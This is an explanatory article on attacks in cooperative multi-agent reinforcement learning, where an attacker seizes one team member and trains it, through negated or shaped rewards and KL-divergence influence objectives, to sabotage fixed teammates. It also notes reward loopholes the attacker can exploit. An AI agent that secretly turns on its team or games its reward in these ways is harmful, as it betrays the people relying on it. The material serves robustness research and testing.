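# Attacker-controlled teammates in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

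## Cooperative teams trained by reinforcement learning and the takeover of one member

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each program, or agent, controls one body or device, such as a unit in a simulated battle, a robot in a swarm, or a traffic signal at a junction. All the agents receive one shared reward, and training adjusts each agent to make that reward as large as possible.

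The members come to depend on one another during training. An attacker who takes control of one member's actions can make the others fail too, without touching their software or sensors. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) suspected that the cooperation that lets a team outperform separate agents also makes it more vulnerable when one member goes wrong.

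### The game and its notation

At every time step, each agent receives an observation, which usually covers only part of the situation, and then takes an action. An agent's policy is the rule that gives a probability for each available action based on what the agent has observed so far. In current systems, the policy is a neural network. Once all the agents have acted, the environment moves to a new state and produces the team reward, a single number that is the same for every member.

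Training maximises the expected discounted return, $\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where $r$ is the team reward and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) used $\gamma = 0.99$ in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

When all members share one reward function, the formal model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). A takeover breaks the assumption of a shared reward, so the attack needs a slightly more general model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which players may have different rewards. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) defines such a game, $\mathcal{G}$, by its members, states, observations, actions,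 transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor $\gamma$.

Here $\mathcal{N} = \{1, \dots, N\}$ is the set of team members. When an attacker seizes one member, the team splits into the attacker, marked $\alpha$, and the $N-1$ teammates, marked $\nu$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations, and the function $O$ gives member $i$'s observation in state $s_t$, $o_{t,i} = O(s_t, i)$. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions, each consisting of one action per member. $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^\alpha, \mathbf{a}^\nu)$ is the probability of the next state, given the current state and every member's action. $R$ stands for the two reward functions, $R^\alpha$ for the attacker and $R^\nu$ for the teammates.

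A single observation rarely tells a member enough, so each policy works from a history $h_{t,i} = [o_{0,i}, a_{0,i}, \dots, o_{t,i}]$, the record of what that member has observed and done. The teammates choose independently of one another, each from its own history, which makes the probability of their joint action a product:

$$\pi^\nu(\mathbf{a}^\nu \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i \in \mathcal{N}^\nu} \pi^\nu(a_i^\nu \mid h_i).$$

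The attacker follows its own policy $\pi^\alpha$ and aims to maximise $J(\pi^\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^\alpha\right]$. The main design choice in building the attack is how to define the attacker's reward $r^\alpha$. The simplest option is the negative of the team reward.

One warning about vocabulary: most papers call the teammates "victims", while Lin and colleagues use that word for the attacked member itself.

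### Training together, acting alone

Deployed agents often cannot share their observations, because bandwidth is limited or the task forbids it, but training usually happens in a simulator where the full state is available. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may therefore use the global state and every member's history during training, while each trained policy runs only on its own member's history.

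QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) gives each member a network that scores every available action from that member's own history. A second network, the mixing network, combines the members' scores $Q_a$ into one estimate $Q_{tot}$ of the team's expected return. It is constrained so that $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_a \ge 0$, which means that raising any member's score can never lower the team's. If each member picks its own highest-scoring action, the team has therefore picked the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$, so the mixing network is not needed after training. Because of the constraint, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which one member's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Lin and colleagues point out that the joint estimate comes from training in which every member chooses its best action, so it predicts the team reward poorly once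 a member misbehaves, and an attacker cannot just use it to look up the most damaging action.

MAPPO is a team version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training single agents. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) train two networks, a policy and a value function. The policy takes a member's local observation and produces its action. The value function estimates the return to come and is used only to reduce noise in the policy's updates. Because it isn't needed after training, it can take global information as input. Where the members have identical observation and action spaces, Yu and colleagues also let them share a single set of parameters, which speeds up learning. Sharing parameters also weakens security, because anyone who extracts the network from one captured robot has the network that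 runs all the others.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, which pairs each agent's policy, the "actor", with a "critic" that judges its actions. The actor uses only its own observation $o_i$, while the critic receives the observations and actions of all agents. The critic can therefore distinguish bad outcomes caused by this agent's action from those caused by another agent's. MADDPG handles continuous actions, such as forces and steering angles, and works in both cooperative and competitive games. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), few people still use MADDPG itself, though its centralised critic has spread widely.

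None of these algorithms monitors the team as a whole at deployment. The mixing network and the critics, the only components that received information about the whole team, are removed after training.

### StarCraft battles as a test

Most experiments on takeover use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II. SMAC includes only small battles, without the game's economy or base-building. A separate learned agent controls each allied unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy.

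A map's name lists its units. In 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight hand to hand. If the sides differ, the allied side comes first, so in 10m vs 11m ten allied Marines face eleven enemy Marines. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within a shooting range of 6. For each unit within its sight range of 9, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type, and for allies also their last action. It receives nothing about units beyond that range, so it can't distinguish a teammate that is out of sight from one that has died.

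Papers report two measures, reward and win rate. The reward scale comes from Rashid and colleagues, who gave the team points for damage dealt, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for killing them all, then rescaled the total so that the maximum per battle was 20. A losing team keeps its reward for damage and kills, so it can lose every battle and still score well above zero. Win rate is the share of battles in which the team kills every enemy within the time limit. Running out of time counts as defeat, so an attacker can succeed by stalling as well as by getting its own side killed.

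Without an attacker, these maps are close to solved. Yu and colleagues report that MAPPO and QMIX reach median win rates of 100% and 95.3% on 2s3z, and 96.9% and 95.3% on 10m vs 11m. The difficulty of the battle therefore explains little of a large drop under attack.

### Takeover, and why it is an ordinary learning problem

In a takeover, the attacker fully controls one member's actions, whereas in an attack that falsifies the member's observations, the member's own policy still chooses the actions. Li and colleagues mention that an attacker could join a distributed system as a legitimate participant and then misbehave, or could hijack a member. They also see the attack as a test that developers can run on their own teams before deployment.

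Their attacker cannot choose which member it seizes or alter the teammates' observations. The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker has no access to the architecture, weights or gradients of the teammates' policies. It may use the global state and the reward while training in simulation, but once deployed it has only the seized member's own observations.

What makes the attack practical is that the teammates' policies are fixed: their parameters do not change while the attack is going on. Fix those policies, and the teammates' choices can go into the rules of the environment:

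$$\mathcal{T}_\alpha(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{h}_t, a_t^\alpha) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^\nu} \pi^\nu(\mathbf{a}^\nu \mid \mathbf{h}_t)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t^\alpha, \mathbf{a}^\nu).$$

The sum runs over every action the teammates might take, weighted by its probability, and becomes an integral when actions are continuous. The attacker's own action is the only term on the right that it can influence at this step. If the state includes the teammates' histories, the environment's transition probabilities are now fixed, and the attacker faces a single-agent learning problem. Lin and colleagues put the attack in this form and trained their attacker with DQN (deep Q-learning), a standard single-agent method. They describe the other members as deterministic, but the argument also holds if the teammates act at random, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

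If the teammates' policies are fixed, the attacker can use any reinforcement learning algorithm that handles partial observation. It does not need the teammates' parameters, because it can learn how they respond by acting and recording the results, just as it learns the rest of the environment. This argument would fail if the teammates kept learning during the attack, because the dynamics the attacker faces would change. Fixed policies are realistic for many deployed systems, though, since operators of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

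### From a hostile opponent to a hostile teammate

That last observation comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), as does the idea of attacking a trained policy through ordinary behaviour. Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning tampered with the input directly, for instance by adding noise to an image. Gleave and colleagues objected that a real attacker seldom has such access; a pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a car's camera but cannot edit its pixels. They asked whether an opponent could beat a strong policy through its movements alone, and called a policy that does so an adversarial policy.

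The tests were two-player zero-sum games between simulated robots. The policies under attack had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against older versions of their opponents. The attacker trained for 20 million time steps using PPO, with a reward only at the end of each game. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

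To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by feeding it a constant, typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, so the attack worked through what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner. In a sumo game, where a wrestler that falls loses, the attacker could not lie down, and it won less often than ordinary wrestlers did against two of three opponents.

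Later work moved from a hostile opponent to a hostile team. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2024) studied a team that attacks a rival team while observing only part of the field, because of obstacles, limited sensor range or closed-off regions. An attacker may see three targets at one moment and none at the next, and a single policy can have trouble learning from such uneven input. SUB-PLAY therefore trains a separate policy for each possible number of targets in view, which makes $N+1$ policies against $N$ opponents, and switches between them as the count changes. It shares experience between neighbouring cases so that rare ones have enough training data. In two simulated games, Predator-prey and World Communication, it did better than the method of Gleave and colleagues. Ma and colleagues rely on the same reduction and prove it for teams, showing that once one side's joint policy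 is fixed, that side becomes part of the environment. Several attackers still face a multi-agent problem after this reduction, while a single seized member faces only a single-agent one.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately avoided cooperative tasks because in a collaborative game such as driving "even the optimal policy may be exploitable". In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a heavy defeat by a robot lying on the floor exposes a fault in training. Teams have no such guarantee. The best possible policy for working with a reliable partner may do terribly with an unreliable one, so a team that collapses when an attacker takes over one member has not necessarily been badly trained.

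A team member that does nothing hurts its team. A Marine that stands idle on 10m vs 11m leaves nine Marines fighting eleven, whereas a blocker that lay still did not harm the runner. The measured damage from a takeover therefore includes both the loss of the member's help and any harm the attacker caused by acting. Only a comparison with an idle or random member can begin to separate the two.

The attacker's teammates have also learned to rely on the role it fills. On 2s3z, Rashid and colleagues observed QMIX teams sending their Zealots forward to block the enemy Zealots while the Stalkers fired from safety behind them. If an attacker takes over one of those Zealots and moves it away, the Stalkers may keep shooting from a spot that is no longer safe. The attacker's position, health and last action are inputs to the policy of every teammate within range, much as the blocker's posture was an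 input to the runner's policy. Gleave's runner had trained to beat a variety of opponents, but members of a cooperative team have typically trained only with each other, and nothing in a shared reward prepares them for a teammate that works against that reward.

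## Training the attacker to minimise the team's reward

The simplest attacker receives the negative of the team reward at every step, $r_t^\alpha = -r_t$. Its training looks like the team's own training with the sign reversed, except that only one member's parameters change. Lin and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta^\alpha} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $\theta^\alpha$ stands for the parameters of the attacker's network. The formula has no separate term for what the teammates do. If the best way to lower the team's score is to walk off the battlefield, training should find that. If misleading the others costs the team more, training should find that instead.

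### How the training works

The attacker learns by playing, so it needs a simulator and a team to play with. Under black-box access it can't see the teammates' weights, but it still has to run their policies repeatedly. Gleave and colleagues assumed unlimited access of this kind. An attacker who could only watch a deployed team would probably have to build an imitation of it first.

Researchers differ on what else the attacker may use during training. Li and colleagues let it use the global state. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the attacker, called a "traitor", has only the seized member's own observations in both training and deployment.

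Lin and colleagues trained their attacker with DQN. The attacker's network gives each available action a score, $Q^\alpha(o, a)$, which estimates the attacker's future return if it takes action $a$ after observing $o$. The attacker plays battles alongside the fixed teammates, usually taking the action with the highest score and sometimes a random one. It stores every step as a record of what it observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. The algorithm then draws random batches of these records and moves each score towards a target:

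$$y = r^\alpha + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^\alpha(o', a').$$

The target adds the reward just received to the highest score available at the next observation, $o'$. An older copy of the network computes that score, so that the target does not shift with every update. Since $r^\alpha$ is the negative of the team reward, the actions that reduce the team's reward most end up with the highest scores. Guo and colleagues used a recurrent version of DQN, whose network keeps a memory between steps and can therefore respond to the whole history.

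Li and colleagues used PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. After a batch of games, the algorithm estimates an advantage $A_t$ for each action taken, meaning how much better the attacker did than a value network had predicted. It then changes the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi^\alpha(a_t^\alpha \mid h_t^\alpha)}{\pi^\alpha_{old}(a_t^\alpha \mid h_t^\alpha)}.$$

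Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Clipping removes any gain from moving a probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in the favoured direction, which stops one unrepresentative batch from changing the policy drastically. On SMAC, Li and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, ran 32 battles in parallel and gave the attacker a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units, which is small by current machine learning standards.

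### One Stalker, five ways of choosing its actions

Lin and colleagues tested the negated reward on 2s3z by taking control of one of the two Stalkers in a team trained with QMIX. They wanted the learned policy as the first stage of an attack that falsifies observations, but they began by letting it control the Stalker directly, which is a takeover. They compared this policy with three cruder ways of choosing the Stalker's actions and ran each method for 500 games.

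| How the Stalker's action is chosen | Average team reward | Team win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its original policy (no attack) | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| A random available action | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action with the lowest joint estimate from the mixing network ("QMIX worst") | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| The action with the lowest score from the Stalker's own network ("local worst") | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| A policy trained on the negated team reward | 9.39 | 0% |

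The paper's abstract gives the win rate without attack as 98.9%. The difference is about five games in 500 and does not affect the comparison between methods.

Most of the damage does not depend on training the attacker. A Stalker acting at random lowers the team's reward by 8.90 points, about 84% of the 10.61-point reduction caused by the trained attacker, and brings the team down to about 17 wins in 500 games. The two sides on this map are equal, so a team that loses the use of a Stalker has four useful units against five. A random Stalker still helps a little, since it will sometimes shoot at an enemy, but it also moves erratically in full view of its teammates. Lin and colleagues did not test a Stalker that stood still, so their results cannot separate the loss of its help from the confusion it caused.

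Win rate is too coarse to rank the remaining attacks. The team won five times against the local-worst attacker and never against the trained one. If the two attackers were equally effective, all five wins would still come against the same one about one time in sixteen. Reward distinguishes the attacks more clearly, although Lin and colleagues report only averages, with no measure of spread.

The two "worst action" methods in the table give a rough measure of chance variation, because they should be nearly identical. QMIX's joint estimate never falls when a member's score rises, so the action with the lowest score in the Stalker's own network must also give the lowest joint estimate, apart from ties. Lin and colleagues in effect ran one method twice, and the results differ by 0.06 points of reward and about two wins. The trained attacker leads the better of the two by 1.13 points, almost nineteen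 times as much. This is only one pair of runs, but it suggests that the advantage of learning is real, if modest.

A greedy attacker takes the lowest-scoring action at every step. The local-worst method does this with only the seized member's own network, which an attacker may well find on the captured device, and needs no simulator or training. The QMIX-worst method is less practical because it also needs the mixing network and the global state, neither of which is available at deployment.

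### Why the lowest-valued action is not the most damaging one

If the team's own networks score every action, it seems odd that always taking the lowest-scoring one should do less harm than a policy learned from scratch. The reason lies in what the scores estimate. Rashid and colleagues train the joint estimate towards the target

$$y^{tot} = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{a}'),$$

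where the maximum runs over all the joint actions the team could take next. The estimate for a bad action is therefore a forecast for a team in which one member makes a single mistake and everyone, including that member, then plays as well as possible. The greedy attacker picks the worst single mistake on the assumption of a full recovery. At the next step it does the same again, although its own previous choice has already made the forecast wrong.

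The trained attacker's scores rest on a different assumption. Expressed in terms of the team reward, its target is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(o', a').$$

The minimum is taken only over the attacker's next action, because the teammates follow fixed policies and the recorded games already include their responses. Each score now estimates the reward the team will receive if the attacker continues to sabotage it as effectively as possible.

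A two-step game without discounting shows how the two can differ. At the first step, the attacker can either help or sabotage. If it helps, the team earns 5 and the teammates move to a position where they depend on the attacker. If it then helps again, the team earns another 5, but if it deserts them, the team earns nothing more. If it sabotages at the first step, the team earns 4 and the teammates fall back to a safer position, where they earn 3 whatever the attacker does.

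| First step | Second step | Team total |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Sabotage | Either | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Help | Desert | 5 + 0 = 5 |

Under a perfectly accurate cooperative forecast, helping at the first step has a value of $5 + \max(5, 0) = 10$ and sabotage has a value of 7. The greedy attacker chooses the lower value and sabotages immediately, which leaves the team with 7. The trained attacker values helping at $5 + \min(5, 0) = 5$ and sabotage at 7, so it helps first and sabotages once its teammates have committed themselves, which leaves the team with 5.

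The attacker would do better by sabotaging at once only if it discounted the future very heavily. With a discount factor $\gamma$, immediate sabotage leaves the team with $4 + 3\gamma$, which is below 5 only when $\gamma$ is less than one third, and $\gamma$ is usually set to 0.99.

The example assumes perfect forecasts, which QMIX does not provide once a member misbehaves. Its training games will contain few battles in which one Stalker stays away throughout, so the mixing network has to extrapolate when that happens. The team also has little need to rank the worst actions accurately, since only the highest-scoring action matters to it.

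Both weaknesses would make greedy sabotage less effective than learned sabotage, and the 1.13-point gap on 2s3z is consistent with either. A researcher could distinguish between them by training the greedy attacker's cooperative forecasts on games with frequent mistakes, to make them more accurate, and measuring how much of the gap remained. Lin and colleagues did not run that test. In their replays, the greedy Stalkers simply hid, while the trained one behaved more elaborately.

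### What to pay the attacker for

On SMAC, the negated team reward is an incomplete measure of sabotage because the attacker earns no points when the team's own units take damage or die. The reward formula in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the team points for damaging enemies, killing them and winning, but deducts none for damage to its own units or their deaths. The attacker's reward is therefore never positive, and its highest possible total is zero, which it gets only if no enemy loses any health.

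Suppose that in one battle the teammates run away until time expires and nobody gets hurt. In another they stand and fight, kill one enemy, and all die. SMAC counts both as defeats. The attacker earns more from the first battle under the negated reward, but could easily earn more from the second under a reward that also counts allied losses. In practice the difference may be smaller, because SMAC's scripted enemy attacks from the start of each battle and the teammates will usually have to fight. Once they are fighting, their deaths help the attacker under either reward, since dead units do no more damage.

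In later experiments on SMAC, the attacker is mostly rewarded directly for allied losses. Li and colleagues reward their attacker for increasing its own side's losses and reducing the enemy's. Guo and colleagues define the attack using the negated team reward, but use a different reward in their experiments. This reward increases when allies take damage or die and when the team loses the battle, and decreases when enemies take damage or die and when the team wins. They scale the total to lie between −20 and 20.

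A shaped reward of this kind, which credits steps towards the goal as well as reaching it, gives the attacker earlier and more frequent feedback. It also suits an attacker that does not know the reward its teammates were trained on. Li and colleagues assume such an attacker, which cannot simply reverse the sign of that reward but can still count casualties in its own simulator.

The drawback is that the attacker may collect its reward without doing what the designer intended. If the seized unit counts as an ally, the attacker earns points when that unit dies, and getting it killed takes no skill. The robot experiment of Li and colleagues has a similar loophole. A swarm has to gather in one place, and the attacker's reward is the distance between all the robots. An attacker can increase that distance by driving away on its own, even if the rest gather as usual, and several of the simpler attacks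 in the experiment did this.

Shaped rewards also make results harder to compare. Li and colleagues plot the attacker's reward, where higher means more damage, while the 9.39 in Lin and colleagues' experiment is the team's reward, where lower means more damage. Converting between the two would require replaying the battles.

A third option is to reward only the result. Samvelyan and colleagues provide a setting in which the team receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and an attacker could receive the reverse. Gleave and colleagues trained their two-player attackers on a reward of this type. It leaves no loophole of the kinds above, but on 2s3z the attacker would learn very little from it. With one Stalker moving at random, the team already loses more than 96% of its games, so an untrained attacker would receive +1 almost every time. A result-only reward works better where an attacker acting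 at random fails, as in Gleave and colleagues' game between a runner and a blocker.

Negating the team's reward can also cause a problem when developers use the attack to improve a team. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that in cooperative games, the negated reward gives agents a reason to sabotage the task itself. If they do, nobody can complete the task and learning stops. The researchers therefore require each agent to remain rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to some possible partner. This rules out an agent that blocks the task whatever its partner does.

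The restriction matters a good deal to a developer, though it would only hinder someone who wants to sabotage the team. A negated-reward attacker looks for any way to lower the score, including ways that no teammate could have blocked. Some battles cannot be won with one unit missing, however well the others play, so a defeat in such a battle reveals no fault in their policies.

### Finding out which actions did the damage

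The negated reward measures how badly the team did, but not why. In a battle where the team has ten Marines, the reward at each step adds up the damage from every Marine that fired. If the attacker moves north and the total falls, the move may have drawn a teammate out of position, or the others may have happened to be out of range. The attacker has to work out the effect of its own action from many noisy examples. This is the credit assignment problem, and it is harder for some kinds of sabotage than for others.

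Withholding help is easy to learn. If the attacker doesn't fire, the enemy loses less health at that step, and the attacker's reward improves immediately. Misleading a teammate takes longer to improve the reward. The attacker moves, the teammate observes the move and responds, the team's formation changes, and several steps later the team does less damage than it otherwise would. Each of these events adds delay and chance variation.

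With the PPO settings that Li and colleagues used, the signal fades quickly. PPO computes an action's advantage from the later gaps between what the value network predicted and what then happened. A gap $k$ steps after the action has a weight of $(0.99 \times 0.95)^k$, which is about a half after 11 steps and below 5% after 50, in battles that can last 150 steps. A trap that takes 50 steps to close will earn proper credit only if the value network lowers its forecast for the team well before the losses begin.

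Early success can also hinder further learning. An attacker that learns to hide already does most of the damage it can, but while hiding it is out of its teammates' sight and can influence them only by being absent. It therefore gathers little experience of how its movements could change what they do. To find a better strategy, it must return to the fight, where its first clumsy attempts to mislead them may well reduce its reward.

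The negated team reward is still a valid objective. With unlimited training and perfect optimisation, it would by definition produce an attacker that minimises the team's return, using deception where that helps. Adding another reward cannot make this attacker more damaging and might make it less so. The argument for an extra reward is that it may help an attacker learn from a limited number of games.

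Li and colleagues make that argument in two parts. First, teammates influence one another, so a change in one's behaviour spreads to the rest, and the attacker has difficulty telling which of its actions had the largest effect. Second, changing the teammates' behaviour is not enough, because a change that is arbitrary, or that looks bad only for the moment, may not make the team fail. They therefore give the attacker the reward $r_t^\alpha + \lambda I_t^\alpha$, where $I_t^\alpha$ measures its influence on the teammates and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that influence. With $\lambda = 0$, the attacker learns from $r_t^\alpha$ alone, which Li and colleagues use as a baseline.

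## Rewarding the attacker for disturbing its teammates

Li and colleagues reward the attacker for influencing its teammates, and they measure that influence with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Two other research groups use more direct measures, namely how much the teammates' actions change and how unfamiliar their positions become. Both of these groups expect the teammates' fixed policies to choose badly in situations that training did not cover.

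### How far the teammates' actions change

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2022), in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare what the teammates do under attack with what they would have done if the seized member had behaved normally. Let $\bar a_t^\alpha$ be the action that the member's original policy would have taken, and $a_t^\alpha$ the action that the attacker takes instead. The attacker tries to maximise

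$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(\mathbf{a}_t^\nu \mid \bar a_t^\alpha, s_t)\,\|\,p(\mathbf{a}_t^\nu \mid a_t^\alpha, s_t)\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they match, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to actions that are likely under $p$. For example, a teammate might normally fire with probability 0.9 and retreat with probability 0.1. The divergence is about 0.04 if the attacker's action shifts those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and about 1.76 if it reverses them.

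This formula does not include the team's reward, so a teammate that switches from firing to retreating adds the same amount to the sum whether the retreat loses the battle or saves the unit.

The formula also has a timing problem if taken literally. All members act simultaneously, so the teammates' actions at step $t$ cannot respond to the attacker's action at that step, and the two distributions should be identical. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacker's action affects the teammates' next actions, once they have observed its result, and the objective makes sense when read that way.

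### Attacking a team from recordings of its play

With white-box access, the attacker can use its teammates' policies to compute the divergence. In Liu and colleagues' black-box setting, it has neither those policies nor the reward function and must work from recordings of the team in action.

The recordings contain the states and every member's actions. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning uses them to estimate the reward that would explain the seized member's behaviour. It trains a classifier, built from a reward function and a policy's action probabilities, to distinguish the recorded behaviour from the policy's. Training the classifier adjusts the reward function, and the policy learns to earn the adjusted reward. This repeats until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two behaviours. Since the members of a cooperative team share one reward, the estimate can stand in for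 the team's reward.

The attacker also needs a model of its teammates and environment to train against. Liu and colleagues use behavioural cloning to imitate the teammates, training a network on recorded data to predict their actions from the state and the seized member's action. A similar network predicts the next state from the current one and everyone's actions. The researchers also reconstruct the seized member's original policy, because the divergence compares the attacker's action with the action under that policy.

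This is a stricter form of black-box access than one that lets the attacker run the teammates' policies as often as it likes. The attacker must still record what every member observes and does, because Liu and colleagues define the state as all the members' observations joined together. Somebody watching a robot swarm from a distance would have much less information.

### Four attacks at four rates

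Liu and colleagues compare four ways of choosing when to interfere and what to do:

- The random attack replaces the member's action at randomly chosen steps with one from a random policy.
- The timed attack waits for moments when the member's own policy strongly prefers one action. It measures the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities, and interferes when the gap exceeds a threshold.
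- The counterfactual attack trains a policy whose reward is the KL divergence, added up over several future steps with a discount. It also learns which steps to attack.
- The zero-sum attack trains a policy to minimise the team's reward. It is the negated-reward attack again, except that under black-box access the reward is an estimate.

The attacks were tested on two teams trained with MADDPG and one trained with QMIX. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks without communicating. In physical deception, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target, and must reach it while spreading out so that an opponent cannot tell which one it is. The third test is the SMAC map 3m, with three Marines on each side.

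The attack rate is the share of time steps at which the attacker replaces the member's action. At 100% the attacker takes over fully, and at lower rates the member's original policy acts the rest of the time. Each cell below gives the white-box result followed by the black-box result. Fewer landmarks, a greater distance from the target, or a lower win rate indicates more damage.

| Test and measure | Attack rate | Random | Timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
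|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: landmarks occupied | 0% | 1.611 | 1.611 | 1.611 | 1.611 |
| | 25% | 1.311 / 1.325 | 1.308 / 1.333 | 1.007 / 1.150 | 1.102 / 1.090 |
| | 50% | 0.958 / 1.058 | 0.955 / 1.048 | 0.786 / 1.002 | 0.868 / 0.847 |
| | 75% | 0.695 / 0.860 | 0.711 / 0.815 | 0.601 / 0.811 | 0.722 / 0.730 |
| | 100% | 0.502 / 0.502 | 0.562 / 0.688 | 0.489 / 0.547 | 0.573 / 0.519 |
| Deception: distance to target | 0% | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
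| | 25% | 0.225 / 0.200 | 0.418 / 0.343 | 0.196 / 0.182 | 0.188 / 0.175 |
| | 50% | 0.326 / 0.324 | 0.470 / 0.499 | 0.211 / 0.201 | 0.277 / 0.200 |
| | 75% | 0.515 / 0.530 | 0.607 / 0.614 | 0.264 / 0.235 | 0.297 / 0.243 |
| | 100% | 0.540 / 0.654 | 0.688 / 0.680 | 0.427 / 0.412 | 0.423 / 0.356 |
| StarCraft 3m: win rate | 0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| | 25% | 32.0% / 47.5% | 18.0% / 13.5% | 19.0% / 13.5% | 21.0% / 52.8% |
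| | 50% | 6.5% / 1.5% | 0% / 0% | 6.0% / 8.0% | 5.0% / 14.4% |
| | 75% | 1.0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3.0% | 0% / 4.0% |
| | 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the table, the timed attack at a 25% rate lowers the win rate to 18.0% with white-box access and 13.5% with black-box access, a loss of about 80 percentage points. The paper's text understates this result, saying that the attack reduces the win rate by at least 18% with white-box access and by 13% with black-box access.

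Liu and colleagues report no measure of spread, but the random attack's results give a rough one. This attack should need no knowledge of the team, so its white-box and black-box results should match. They differ by as much as 0.165 landmarks in navigation, 0.114 units of distance in deception and 15.5 percentage points on 3m. Smaller gaps between attacks could easily be due to chance.

### What training the attacker adds

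In navigation, training the attacker adds almost nothing at a 100% rate, where it chooses every action of the teammate it controls. Random actions leave the team covering 0.502 landmarks on average, while the other three attacks leave it covering between 0.489 and 0.573 under white-box access. At this rate, the team has lost one of its three members whichever actions the attacker chooses.

The random member also seems to disrupt its teammates, which suggests that an attacker can do so even without training. If the three agents had shared the work equally, each would have accounted for about 0.54 landmarks, and the remaining two would have covered about 1.07, but they covered less than half of that. This estimate is crude because the agents may not contribute equally.

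Training the attacker matters more at low attack rates. At 25%, the white-box team loses 0.300 landmarks under the random attack, 0.509 under the zero-sum attack and 0.604 under the counterfactual attack. The random attack's results differ by only 0.014 at this rate, so the advantage of the trained attacks is probably real. At 50%, the counterfactual attack is still ahead of the random attack by 0.172, but by 75% the zero-sum attack has fallen slightly behind the random one. One likely reason is that a member attacked a quarter of the time still does most of its job, so the damage depends on choosing the right moments and actions. The member also stays among its teammates, where it can affect them.

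Liu and colleagues say the timed attack is the strongest because it interferes only at important moments, but the reductions in reward they cite were measured at a 100% rate. At that rate the attack replaces every action, so timing cannot matter. Its greater effect in deception must come from the actions it substitutes or from chance. Timing may well help on 3m at 25%, where the team wins 18.0% and 13.5% of battles under the timed attack, compared with 32.0% and 47.5% under the random one. In navigation at the same rate, the two attacks have practically the same effect.

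In physical deception, both trained attacks do less damage than random actions at every rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks aimed at other agents work best in purely cooperative tasks, and this task includes an opponent. The damage measure may also contribute, because distance to the target does not reflect whether the attacker has revealed the target to the opponent. But the counterfactual and zero-sum attacks also reduced the team's reward least in this test, so the measure does not fully explain the result.

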